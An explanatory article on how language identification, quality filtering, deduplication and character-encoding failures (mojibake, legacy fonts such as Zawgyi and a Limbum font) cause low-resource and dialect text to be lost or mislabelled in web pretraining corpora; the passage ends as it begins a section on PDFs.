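# How language identification and encoding errors skew whose text survives corpus filtering

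## How a web page becomes training text

Corpus filtering is the automatic selection of text for training language models. A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from a very large body of text called its pretraining corpus. Much of that text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2007. Its November 2026 crawl alone holds 2.2 billion pages, too many for people to read, so programs label each page with a language, discard text that looks poorly written and remove copies.

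These programs make more mistakes on low-resource languages (those with little digital text, however many people speak them), non-standard dialects, and scripts with a history of incompatible encodings. Each mistake either removes a community's text from the corpus (loss) or adds other text under that community's label (pollution).

FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the company Hugging Face, is unusually well documented. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) published the code and tested the main steps by training small models on the results. Most pipelines resemble FineWeb's, though the order varies. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) put language filtering first, then simple rules, then quality classifiers, then the removal of duplicates, but note that real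 pipelines depart from this order.

### From bytes to plain text

The archive stores a blog post in Wolof, the most widely spoken language of Senegal, as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. A character encoding maps those numbers to characters. Unicode is the universal character set, and UTF-8 is its usual encoding. In the November 2025 crawl, Common Crawl detected UTF-8 in 90.8% of HTML pages, ISO-8859-1, an older encoding for Western European languages, in 5.7%, and no encoding in 1.7%. The roughly 9% of pages not detected as UTF-8 amount to some 200 million. W3Techs (2026) reports a UTF-8 share of 99.0%, but it counts websites instead of pages and leaves out sites whose encoding it could not establish.

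FineWeb's developers used an open-source program, Trafilatura, to turn pages into text. Trafilatura first checks whether a page's bytes are valid UTF-8. If they aren't, it runs encoding detectors, which guess the encoding from byte patterns. If every guess fails, it puts a replacement character wherever it cannot read a byte. A wrong guess produces garbled text, known as mojibake. For example, the Wolof word *jërëjëf* ("thank you"), saved in ISO-8859-1 and read in an encoding for Cyrillic, becomes *jлrлjлf*. The developers of ftfy, a tool that repairs mojibake, largely blame encoding detectors for the problem.

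Extraction then strips the menus, advertisements and other boilerplate around the post. This improves the training text. A model that Penedo and colleagues trained on Trafilatura's output beat one trained on the plain-text files that Common Crawl supplies. But extraction affects languages differently. One of Trafilatura's patterns for leftover link text lists phrases in English and German ("More on this", "Mehr zum Thema"), so it would miss equivalents in Wolof. The clean-up code also deletes every character that the programming language Python classes as non-printable, including the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that standard Persian spelling uses inside many words.

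### How a language identifier labels a sentence

Language identification (LID) automatically labels a text with its language. Most large projects use classifiers built on fastText, an open-source program, and *OpenLID-v3* (2026) describes these as the de facto standard. Albalak and colleagues give fastText's speed as 1,000 documents per second on one processor core. At that rate, a monthly crawl takes about 600 core-hours. Larger neural networks can be more accurate, but they need too much compute to use at this scale.

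Language identification relies on counting short sequences of characters. The documentation for CLD3, Google's language identifier, gives the example of "banana", which contains four three-letter sequences: *ban*, *ana*, *nan* and *ana*, so *ana* makes up half of them. Some sequences are common in one language and rare in others, so the mixture in a text is usually enough to tell languages apart.

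Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, set out how fastText gets from sequences to a label. Training assigns a vector, a list of numbers, to each character sequence and to each frequent word. A word's vector is the sum of its own entry, if it has one, and those of the sequences inside it, which by default run to at most six characters. The average over all the words gives one vector $e$ for the text. Every language $l$ on the model's list also has a vector $b_l$, and the product $b_l \cdot e$ is that language's score. A final function, the softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

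$$P(l \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\exp(b_l \cdot e)}{\sum_{k} \exp(b_k \cdot e)}$$

The language with the largest share becomes the label, and its share is the model's confidence.

Radoła and colleagues ran the line "i the same lady how u doing" through GlotLID, a fastText identifier with labels for about 2,000 languages. GlotLID labelled it Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, which was also its top label for "same" and "lady" on their own. "Same" is also a Norwegian word. The sequences the model uses from "lady" include *lad*, *ady* and *lady*, and most of these also occur in other languages.

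Suppose the model has only three labels and scores the line 2.6 for Norwegian, 2.0 for English and 0.5 for Dutch. The softmax converts these scores to shares of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, so the output is "Norwegian, 0.60". The pipeline discards any document whose score falls below a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.65 the line is discarded, but at 0.5 this English text enters the Norwegian corpus.

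Text length matters a great deal because short texts have few sequences to average over. GlotLID gave the correct language a mean score of 0.98 on sentences from a clean, professionally translated test set, but 0.31 on single words.

The formula makes the shares add up to 1 even when the text's language is missing from the list. Removing Norwegian from the list in the invented example raises English's share from 0.33 to 0.82 for the same text. High confidence therefore means only that one listed language fits much better than the others on the list.

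CLD3's list of roughly a hundred languages does not include Wolof, so the blog post will get some other label. If the score falls below the threshold, the pipeline drops the post; otherwise, the post contaminates another language's corpus. Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, is also missing from the list, and Amharic is the only listed language that shares its script. GlotLID reduces the problem with extra labels for scripts it does not support and for common kinds of non-linguistic noise, which keep some of this material out of real languages' corpora. But people speak more than 7,000 languages, while fastText's own ready-made identifier covers 176, and even GlotLID lacks labels for most. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model always scores zero on a language it does not include.

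### The English cut

Developers choose the threshold, and their choices differ widely. Albalak and colleagues compare several English corpora. C4, an early corpus from Google, required a probability of 0.99. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, required 0.5, which removed 61.7% of web pages. FineWeb required a fastText score of at least 0.65 for English. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) report in *FineWeb2* that about 40% of all documents met that threshold. The other 60% became the starting point for the FineWeb2 corpus, a companion to FineWeb in more than 1,000 languages.

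Dolma and FineWeb kept nearly the same share of pages with English-score thresholds of 0.5 and 0.65. The comparison is loose because they drew on different crawls, but it suggests that only a small share of web pages score between those thresholds. It doesn't show who wrote those pages, and Albalak and colleagues warn that a strict English threshold works against minority dialects such as African American English.

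The division also leaves some English pages with no correct place in either corpus. An English page that scores 0.60 fails FineWeb's test and passes into the pool for FineWeb2, which contains no English. The reverse error removes text in other languages. A page in an English-based creole that scores 0.70 as English never reaches that pool, so FineWeb2 cannot recover it.

A single threshold for every language also works poorly because scores are lower for languages with a close relative on the list, often one far more common on the web. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each language, at one standard deviation below the median score of the pages with that label, but no lower than 0.3 and no higher than 0.9.

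### Counting the errors

Tests of language identifiers often use four measures. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pages, 1,000 of them in Wolof, and an identifier sorts them as follows (the counts are invented).

| | Labelled Wolof | Given another label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in Wolof | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Pages in other languages | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 890 | 9,110 | 10,000 |

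Recall is the share of texts in a language that are labeled as that language. Here it is 800 of 1,000 Wolof pages, or 80%, so 200 pages are lost. Precision is the share of texts with the label that are actually in the language. Here it is 800 of 890, or about 90%, and the other 90 pages pollute the Wolof corpus. The false positive rate divides those 90 pages by the 9,000 that are not in Wolof, which gives 1%. This rate makes the labeling look much more reliable than precision does, and the difference grows as the language gets rarer.

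F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 85% here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an identifier can't get a high F1 by labelling every page Wolof, which gives perfect recall but very low precision, or by labelling only the page most likely to be Wolof. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report macro-averages, which count every language equally; an average over pages would mostly reflect English.

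### Rules, quality scores and copies

Labeled text must still pass the quality filters, the rules and classifiers that discard documents judged poor training material. The rules count surface features. C4's developers dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark and pages with fewer than five sentences. When Penedo and colleagues tried the punctuation rule on its own, it removed around 30% of all tokens, so they replaced it with three milder rules. These discard a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The three rules together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about one percentage point.

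A poem in short lines fails the last rule in any language. Other rules depend on the language. Words average fewer characters in Chinese and more in German, and many scripts do not mark word boundaries, so even checking a minimum word count requires special software.

Some pipelines add a quality classifier, a model that scores each document. To create a stricter subset, FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and kept documents that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Models trained on the subset did considerably better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but a larger share of the text was about education and history, and a smaller share was about entertainment, travel and business. If the Wolof post is about a wedding,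 such a filter would probably remove it even if it is well written.

Many pipelines remove duplicates last, but FineWeb's does it midway and FineWeb2's does it before applying the quality rules. FineWeb's method, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in any one group. If two documents have similarity $s$, the fraction of their combined distinct runs that appear in both, the probability of a match is $1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$. This is about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and almost 100% at 0.9. The pipeline keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster of duplicates.

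Deduplication can remove the better text. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, which eliminated up to 90% of the data in the oldest crawls. They then trained one model on the text that remained from a 2013 crawl and another on the text that had been removed, after deduplicating the removed text separately. The removed text produced the better model. The remaining text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, which had no duplicates to match. The final version of FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl.

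### From filtering errors to a model's values

The worry that these steps change which cultures' norms a model absorbs joins four claims:

1. Filters err more often on some communities' writing than on others'.
2. The errors change what text survives, and not only how much.
3. The change in text alters what the model can do.
4. It also alters the values the model expresses.

Each claim can be true even if the next is false. Filters might make more errors on some kinds of text than others and still remove mostly spam. A model might make up for missing Wolof text with what it learns from other languages. A model that handles Wolof badly won't necessarily express different opinions as a result, because its answers also depend on the instructions and human feedback developers train it on after pretraining.

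The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Labelled test sets provide evidence on the first, and people can check the second by reading samples of a finished corpus. The third needs an ablation, an experiment that trains otherwise identical models with and without one processing step. FineWeb's developers trained more than 70 models in their experiments and judged the filters by eight English benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, which would not detect a shift from one community's norms to another's. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues extended the tests to nine languages while designing the pipeline, and they acknowledge that their tasks do not measure bias or diversity.

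Nearly all of this evidence comes from open corpora, because outsiders cannot inspect the corpora behind the leading closed models. Developers often treat their selection methods as "closely guarded trade secrets" (Penedo and colleagues), and even some models with public weights, such as Llama 3, have unpublished training data. Some companies also run their own crawlers. Error rates measured in FineWeb2 or C4 therefore apply to a closed model only to the extent that its developers use similar sources and tools. Such similarity is plausible for steps that take little compute, like LID, since every developer faces the same volume of text, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

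## Why small error rates overwhelm a rare language

The invented Wolof test set was 10% Wolof, and a false positive rate of 1% still left a corpus that was about 90% Wolof. On the web, a small language's share can be a million times lower. At that share, the same error rate would leave almost no Wolof in the Wolof corpus. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues set out this argument in *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) after running into the problem at Google while trying to build a web corpus in 1,000 languages.

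### From error rates to precision

Suppose a language makes up a share $x$ of a crawl of $N$ pages. An identifier with recall $r$ finds $xrN$ of its pages. With a false positive rate $f$, it also gives the label to $(1-x)fN$ pages in other languages. $N$ cancels, so the precision of the resulting corpus is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{xr}{xr + (1-x)f}$$

Caswell and colleagues imagine a web of 100 billion pages, 10,000 of them in the target language. Their identifier has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. It finds 9,900 of the 10,000 pages, but it also mislabels about 10 million pages in other languages. Its precision is therefore about 9,900 out of 10,009,900, or just under 0.1%.

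If a test set contains 100 languages in equal amounts, $x$ is 1% and the formula gives the same identifier a precision of 99%. Only $x$ changes in the table below.

| Pages in the language, out of 100 billion | Share of the crawl | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1% | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 91% |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.00001% | 0.1% |

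Solving the formula for $f$ gives the error rate that a target precision $p$ requires:

$$f = \frac{xr}{1-x} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Reaching 90% precision in the 10,000-page example requires $f$ to be about 1.1 in 100 million, roughly 9,000 times lower than 0.01%. That rate allows 1,100 wrong pages in the whole crawl. Better recall hardly helps, since perfect recall would add only 100 pages.

The assumed rate of 0.01% is realistic, since Caswell and colleagues' identifier for 212 languages averaged about that on clean test sentences. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports lower averages, of 1.8 to 2.7 in 100,000, for recent methods on a test with 1,940 labels. Even the best of these methods would put nearly 1.8 million wrong pages in the example's corpus, for a precision of about 0.5%. Part of the apparent progress comes from using more labels, because the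 same number of mistakes spread over more labels gives a lower average per label.

False positives are also spread unevenly across languages. In the basic version of Meister and colleagues' identifier, a third of them were assigned to 1,084 languages that together made up 3.8% of the test lines. Nearly all of these languages had little training data, so training had barely moved their statistics from the model's starting values. As a result, those statistics fitted text in many languages moderately well.

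### Why the identifier can't just allow for rarity

An identifier could take into account that some languages are rare. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, show what happens if it does. By Bayes' rule, the score of a language is the probability of the text given that language, multiplied by the prior, which is the language's probability before anyone looks at the text. Suppose English has a prior of 0.4 and a rare language a prior of one in a million. A text then arrives that fits the rare language 100 times better:

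$$\text{English: } 10^{-4} \times 0.4 = 4 \times 10^{-5} \qquad \text{rare language: } 10^{-2} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-8}$$

The odds favor English by 4,000 to one, so English is the right guess. But an identifier that always guesses English at such odds will almost never find the rare language.

Developers tend to even out the training data across languages, which makes rare languages easier to find but lets in more false positives. Caswell and colleagues used the same amount of training data for every language because they wanted to find whatever scarce text existed. They also examined OSCAR, a public corpus built with fastText's ready-made language identifier, which had not been trained to boost rare languages in this way. Among OSCAR's 30 smallest languages, median precision was 89%, but the median corpus had fewer than 40 sentences. The two projects crawled different parts of the web,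 so the comparison is rough, but it fits the theory that boosting rare languages brings in far more text from other languages, while leaving them unboosted finds hardly any of their text.

### Where the wrong pages come from

The single rate $f$ is an average over everything else on the web. If $w_k$ is language $k$'s share of the other pages, and $f_k$ is the fraction of those pages that get the target's label, then

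$$f = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

A common language can therefore dominate the sum. Suppose English makes up 40% of the other pages, and the identifier mistakes one English page in 1,000 for Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language. English alone then adds 0.04% to $f$, or 40 million pages in a crawl of 100 billion.

Errors that confuse a rare language with a more common relative are also the hardest to remove. "Abeg, you fit help me?" is recognizably Pidgin, but Caswell and colleagues point out that "Structured, goal-oriented education" reads the same in Pidgin and English, so no identifier can determine from those words alone which language the writer was using.

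Other false positives come from languages or scripts missing from the model's training data. Most of the text labelled Uyghur in Caswell and colleagues' crawl was really Kazakh and Kyrgyz in the Arabic script. The model had been trained on those two languages only in Cyrillic, and Uyghur was the nearest match. More recent corpora have the same problem. *OpenLID-v3* reports that half the Bosnian text in HPLT 3.0, a large European multilingual corpus, was Serbian in Latin script, because the identifier had been trained on Serbian only in Cyrillic. The paper also says that Ligurian, a language of northwestern Italy, became a "trash bin" for text that fitted no label. Some of that text was probably in Francoprovençal, a neighbouring language that the identifier had no label for and labelled Ligurian in tests.

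Unrelated languages can also share a few character sequences by chance. Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, looks nothing like English, but its fifth most common four-letter sequence, *essa*, also occurs in "essay". The web is full of advertisements for essay-writing services and similar pages that repeat the word. Half the sentences in the crawl labeled Oromo contained "essay" at least three times.

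Repeated letters can mislead a language identifier even when they don't form a word. In a line such as "MEEEEEEE", one sequence makes up nearly the whole text, so any language in which that sequence is slightly more common gets a very high score. Caswell and colleagues found this kind of text in 26% of their corpus for Pular, a West African language. Spaces between letters, l i k e t h i s, also mislead the identifier, because they break up the sequences it relies on. Most of their "Chechen" text was Russian spaced this way, and most of their "Lambadi" text was Telugu with the same spacing.

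A unique script keeps other languages out of a corpus only if people don't use its characters to write those languages. Divehi, the language of the Maldives, has its own script, and its corpus was almost 99% correct. Cherokee also has its own script, but only 16% of its corpus was in Cherokee. Some Cherokee characters look like Latin letters, and people use them to decorate English posts.

### What the crawl contained

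Caswell and colleagues trained identifiers for up to 1,629 languages. The largest identifier had a median F1 of 97.9% on text held out from training. They ran a 224-language version, with a median F1 of 96.8%, on a crawl of about 100 billion documents. As a precaution, they labelled each sentence separately and kept only sentences whose label matched the most common label on the page.

Speakers of each language, or of a close relative, then judged samples from 17 of the resulting corpora. Median precision was 5.5%, with a range from 98.8% for Divehi to 1% for Zhuang, a language of southern China, and zero for Guinea-Bissau Creole. Seventeen languages are too few to estimate the average for hundreds, and the researchers did not pick them at random. But the result shows that a language identifier can have an F1 above 95% and still produce a corpus that is nearly all noise.

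### Word lists, and what they throw away

The researchers tried three remedies. The simplest one compares each sentence with a list of known words, typically about 15,000 per language, and discards the sentence if fewer than 20% of its words are on the list. This removes the "essay" pages because most of their words are not Oromo. It removes little of the English in a Nigerian Pidgin corpus because the two languages share so much vocabulary.

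For such cases, the researchers made short lists of distinctive words. A word ranks high if it is frequent in the target language but rare in a sample of 7 million web sentences, and it ranks lower if it appears in many other languages. "Wetin" ("what"), for example, is a good marker of Nigerian Pidgin. The filter keeps a sentence if it contains at least one listed word, and each list is long enough to keep at least 90% of clean test sentences.

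The third remedy was a better identifier, a transformer, which is the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained it on labelled sentences and on the noisy crawl, so it learned from the kind of text it would have to sort. The table shows the percentage of sentences in the right language after each remedy was applied on its own.

| | No remedy | 20% of words on a list | One distinctive word | Transformer |
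|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 5 | 78 | 80 | 33 |
| Cherokee | 16 | 95 | 97 | 47 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 3 | 4 | 83 |
| Ahirani | 49 | 38 | 46 | 96 |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median of 17 languages | 5.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 71.2 |

The transformer did best overall, with a median of 71.2%, but the best method depends on the source of the errors. Word lists work well against unrelated text, such as English in the Oromo corpus. The transformer works better for Bhojpuri, which shares many words with Hindi. No method worked for Guinea-Bissau Creole, which is close to Portuguese and also to Papiamentu, a Caribbean creole that the model didn't cover.

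All three remedies remove some genuine text along with the wrong pages. The earlier example had 9,900 right pages and 10 million wrong ones. A filter that keeps 90% of the right pages and 1% of the wrong ones would leave 8,910 right pages and 100,000 wrong ones, so precision would still be only 8%. To reach 90% precision, the filter would have to let through only about one wrong page in 10,000. A developer can get closer to that by requiring more listed words, but each increase also removes more genuine text, starting with short sentences, unusual spellings and topics that the list doesn't cover.

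The transformer's median recall on clean test sentences was 98.7%, but Caswell and colleagues' other figures imply that it can lose much more text on the web. Of every 1,000 crawled sentences labelled Ahirani, a language of western India, about 491 were in Ahirani. The transformer kept 134, of which about 129 were in Ahirani. Only about a quarter of the genuine sentences therefore survived, although the same model recognized 98.6% of Ahirani sentences in the clean test. By the same calculation, about 43% of genuine sentences survived for Surjapuri, which is also related to Hindi, and about 95% for Kinyarwanda. These estimates rest on samples of roughly 100 sentences, and some judges may have counted sentences in a related language as Ahirani, but such errors seem unlikely to explain away a loss of three quarters.

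Requiring two identifiers to agree also removes text that should be kept. *OpenLID-v3* reports that this gave the highest precision on a test of three regional languages of Italy, but removed 45% of the Venetian samples. On a set of Twitter users writing in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, the two identifiers never agreed, so requiring agreement would have discarded every user.

Word lists also depend on clean reference text. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues required each document to contain at least two very common words of its language. They noticed that two terabytes of text, most of it English and German, had been labeled as Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers. Their list of common Dagbani words came from Wikipedia and included many English ones, because editors of small Wikipedias often copy in English articles to translate later. With a list from a cleaned Wikipedia,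 the filter removed more than 99% of the text labeled as Dagbani.

Penedo and colleagues then added a filter for small languages that checks documents for distinctive words. A word qualifies if at least 85% of its occurrences, across reference texts in all languages, are in the target language. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained no such word, and the pipeline discards those documents. Native speakers later checked the results for three languages. The word list for Nigerian Pidgin was so short that the filter removed genuine Pidgin, so the developers also kept any document whose web address contained a term such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng".

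That exception uses information from outside the text, which Dent and colleagues want identifiers to do more often. They argue that filtering afterwards limits the damage without solving the problem. Louisiana Creole is extremely rare on the web, but in an online group for people learning it, the likely languages are Creole, English and perhaps French. In the precision formula, context raises $x$. If a language makes up 1% of the pages on a set of local sites, an identifier that achieved 0.1% precision on the whole web would achieve 99% there, provided its error rates stayed the same. This approach is hard to apply because fastText and CLD3 have no easy way to use such information, and public test sets usually leave out where a text came from. It would also miss people who write in a small language on large international sites.

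### A threshold for each language

Raising the confidence threshold is another way to trade pollution for loss. Many corpora use one threshold for all languages, such as 0.7 in mC4, Google's multilingual corpus. FineWeb2's developers instead set one for each language, which as a formula is

$$t = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \text{median} - \text{standard deviation}\}\}$$

Two invented languages illustrate the formula. Language A has no close relatives, and its pages have a median score of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Subtracting the standard deviation from the median gives a threshold of 0.83. Language B is closely related to a common language, so the identifier rarely assigns its pages high scores. Their median is 0.52 and their standard deviation is 0.27. The difference is 0.25, which the formula raises to 0.3. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would have discarded more than half of B's pages.

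The real values vary just as widely. Arabic has a threshold of 0.88, which removes about 5% of the pages labeled Arabic. Swahili has the minimum threshold, 0.3, which removes 64% of the pages labeled Swahili. In the developers' training runs, the threshold from the formula fell in the best-performing range for seven of nine languages.

One weakness of the formula is that it uses every page with the label, including mislabelled ones, so in a badly polluted corpus the median mostly reflects mislabelled pages. Half the pages labelled Swahili scored below about 0.19, so without the minimum of 0.3 the formula would have set a threshold low enough to keep most of them.

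The formula also doesn't account for differences among writers of the same language. Suppose a page in standard A scores 3 points higher for A than for the only other plausible language. The softmax converts that lead into a confidence of 0.95. Another writer spells words as they sound in a regional dialect, so fewer character sequences match those the model learned from edited text. If the lead shrinks to 1.5 points, confidence falls to 0.82. The label is still correct, but the filter removes the page because the threshold is 0.83. Most pages in A are in the standard variety, so they largely determine the median and therefore the threshold that dialect pages must meet. Informal posts also tend to be short, which lowers scores further.

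Some evidence supports the first step of this mechanism. Meister and colleagues note that leaving out accents in French or Vietnamese changes the character sequences enough to make identifiers less accurate and their scores less reliable. *OpenLID-v3* gives examples from parliamentary debates in Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia. In a sample of 50 Croatian sentences that the combined identifiers assigned to none of the three languages, 64% were colloquial or ungrammatical, often long run-on sentences with little punctuation. In another 50 Croatian sentences that they labelled Bosnian, 36% contained older Serbo-Croatian word forms, which are no longer standard in Croatian but remain common among older speakers. These samples cover only wrongly labelled sentences and don't include the confidence scores of correctly labelled dialect text. They make it likely that text by non-standard writers falls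 below thresholds more often, but they don't provide an estimate of how many writers are affected.

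## How encoding failures corrupt text and disguise its language

Text in a dialect at least reaches the language identifier in the characters its writer typed. Other text arrives as different characters altogether, so the identifier has to label something nobody wrote. There are four common causes:

- A program reads a page's bytes with the wrong encoding.
- The writer used a font that gives ordinary character codes a private meaning.
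- A PDF looks right on screen but yields the wrong characters when a program extracts its text.
- Later processing damages correct Unicode text, or the text contains the same letter in several forms that look identical.

Any of these can cause loss and pollution at once.

### A Russian stove in a Lombard corpus

Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, audited corpora of Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. One of their examples of "non-language" begins "Ïå÷ü 50õ50 ñì" and was paired, as Lombard, with the English "Tues, 1/10 - This Is Us" in a translation corpus. The line is garbled Russian. It begins "Печь 50х50 см" ("stove, 50×50 cm") and then gives the material, 10 mm sheet.

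The line was originally in Windows-1251, an older encoding for Cyrillic. A later program read it as Windows-1252, the equivalent for Western European languages. Both encodings use one byte per character. They agree on bytes 0 to 127, which cover digits, basic punctuation and unaccented Latin letters, but they differ on most of the others. The first word consists of four bytes:

| Byte | In hexadecimal | Windows-1251 | Windows-1252 |
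|---|---|---|---|
| 207 | CF | П | Ï |
| 229 | E5 | е | å |
| 247 | F7 | ч | ÷ |
| 252 | FC | ь | ü |

The "50" survived because both encodings use the same bytes for digits. The program reported no error because Windows-1252 assigns a character to all but five of the 256 possible bytes. In Windows-1251, those five bytes stand for letters that Russian does not use but Serbian or Macedonian does, such as ђ and ќ. If the program substitutes a replacement character for each byte it cannot read, the same mistake permanently destroys those letters in the two smaller languages, while Russian text remains recoverable.

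UTF-8 is stricter, and these four bytes are not valid in it because byte 207 can only begin a two-byte character and byte 229 cannot complete one. Trafilatura would rule out UTF-8 in its first check but would still have to guess which of the older encodings was right. In a Greek encoding, for example, the same bytes give "Οεχό".

The opposite mistake is easier to undo. In UTF-8, "Печь" takes eight bytes, and a program that reads them as Windows-1252 produces "ÐŸÐµÑ‡ÑŒ". Converting those characters back to Windows-1252 bytes gives valid UTF-8, which rarely happens by accident, so the result is probably the original text. ftfy attempts only this kind of repair. The stove line can't be checked this way, so a program would need some knowledge of Russian to choose "Печь" over "Οεχό" or "Ïå÷ü".

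### Fonts with a private alphabet

Before suitable keyboards and Unicode fonts were available, many people typed ordinary characters and used a special font to display them as the letters they wanted. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (Bapna, Caswell et al., 2022) gives an example from Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. The writer types "172is4wo" and the font displays an Ewe word, but a program that processes the text has only the typed characters.

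Bapna and colleagues found such fonts in Ewe, Kashmiri, Navajo, Meiteilon (India), Mooré (Burkina Faso) and Tamazight (North Africa). Most examples came from the project's professional translators, so people who write for a living were still using these fonts. The researchers think some languages probably have a "large, hidden portion" of text in these or other fonts. That inference is reasonable, but they did not count such text on the web.

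A study of Limbum, a language of north-western Cameroon, shows what a font of this kind does to a corpus. Babalola, Ankeli and Ntohsi (2026), in *Tone Generation in an Unsupported Language*, had about 8,800 pairs of English and Limbum texts, 84% of them from the New Testament. They found that the New Testament used a font that draws Limbum letters and tone marks in place of French accented characters:

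| Character in the file | What the font draws |
|---|---|
| á | the vowel ɛ |
| ú | the vowel ʉ |
| ñ | the consonant ŋ |
| è or ì after a vowel | a grave accent on that vowel (low tone) |
| ê, â, î or û after a vowel | a circumflex on that vowel (falling tone) |

The word *ŋgàŋ*, for example, becomes *ñgaèñ* in the file. A program would read some vowels as accented letters and the tone marks as extra vowels. Tone marks distinguish words in Limbum, where *làa* means "say" and *laa* means "cook".

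Babalola and colleagues converted the text to Unicode and measured the difference it made. They fine-tuned NLLB-200, a translation model with no previous training on Limbum, on about 7,000 pairs, using the old encoding in some runs and Unicode in others. They then converted the translations from the old-encoding runs to Unicode and scored all the translations against the same references. They used chrF++, which rates how many character sequences and words a translation shares with a reference, on a scale up to 100.

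| | Trained on the old encoding | Trained on Unicode |
|---|---|---|
| chrF++ | 43.6 | 44.3 |
| Correct tone, among words translated correctly | 94.6% | 94.7% |

The gain of 0.7 points was clearly significant in only one of three runs, and about half of it came from quotation marks, which the models trained on the old encoding could not produce. The old encoding distorted the measurements far more. Without conversion, the first group's translations scored 45.8, because each tone mark counted as an extra matching letter. In the unconverted text, 57% of running words would also have appeared to have an ambiguous tone pattern, when the true figure was 35%.

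So a model can learn from text in a legacy font almost as well as from Unicode, at least for translation into one language. But the researchers already knew that the text was Limbum, and nearly all of the New Testament used the same font. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a web filter, which has to identify the language first, could recognize such text. It also didn't test mixed encodings. A web corpus may contain the same word in both encodings, which would force a model to learn it twice.

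### Burmese and Zawgyi

A legacy encoding called Zawgyi became the norm for much of Myanmar. Htet and Dras (2025), in *Myanmar XNLI*, trace this to a delay in software support. Unicode added the Burmese script in September 1999, but Windows could not display a Unicode-compliant Burmese font until 2005. Several incompatible solutions appeared in the meantime, and the most successful was the Zawgyi font. Internet users in Myanmar split into those who used Zawgyi and those who used Unicode.

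Zawgyi is harder to detect than the Limbum font because it uses the codes that Unicode reserves for the Burmese script, but gives many of them different meanings. Five common signs are shifted by one place: Zawgyi's codes 1039 to 103D correspond to Unicode's 103A to 103E. Zawgyi also puts some signs in the order in which they appear on the line, whereas Unicode puts them after the consonant they modify. The word for Myanmar, မြန်မာ, shows both differences:

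| Position | Unicode | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1019 (m) | 103B (r) |
| 2 | 103C (r) | 1019 (m) |
| 3 | 1014 (n) | 1014 (n) |
| 4 | 103A (no vowel) | 1039 (no vowel) |
| 5 | 1019 (m) | 1019 (m) |
| 6 | 102C (long a) | 102C (long a) |

In Unicode, 103B is a form of *y*, and 1039 stacks one consonant on top of another. A Unicode font therefore displays the Zawgyi version as ျမန္မာ, which is not a word. Zawgyi also represents some Burmese shapes with codes that Unicode assigns to Shan, Mon and Karen, three minority languages of Myanmar, so a language identifier could mistake Burmese text for one of them.

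*MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) is a 419-language corpus that Google researchers drew from Common Crawl. Its notes describe Zawgyi as the most popular font on Burmese websites until 2019. Many people switched to Unicode around that time. Htet and Dras credit the switch to a large community effort, which included automatic conversion on Facebook and a free program called Myanmar Tools. They add that some Burmese text online is still encoded in Zawgyi.

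Checking for valid UTF-8 cannot distinguish the two encodings, because text in either can pass. Myanmar Tools uses the sequence of codes to estimate how likely a text is to be Zawgyi, much as a language identifier compares languages. It then replaces and reorders the codes. For *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2019) collected about 28 million distinct lines of Burmese, mostly or entirely from Common Crawl, and found text in both encodings. They used Myanmar Tools to convert the Zawgyi text, as Kudugunta and colleagues did for MADLAD-400.

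This solution depended on Burmese having tens of millions of speakers and the attention of large technology companies. Limbum has between 130,000 and 1.3 million speakers, depending on the estimate, and three researchers, one of them a native speaker, built its converter.

### PDFs that look right

A PDF primarily records how a page looks. To show a word, it lists numbered shapes from a font and where to draw them. A separate table gives the character each shape represents. If this table is missing or wrong, a person can still read the page normally, but a program that extracts the text gets the wrong characters. A scanned page has no characters until optical character recognition (OCR) software predicts them from the image.

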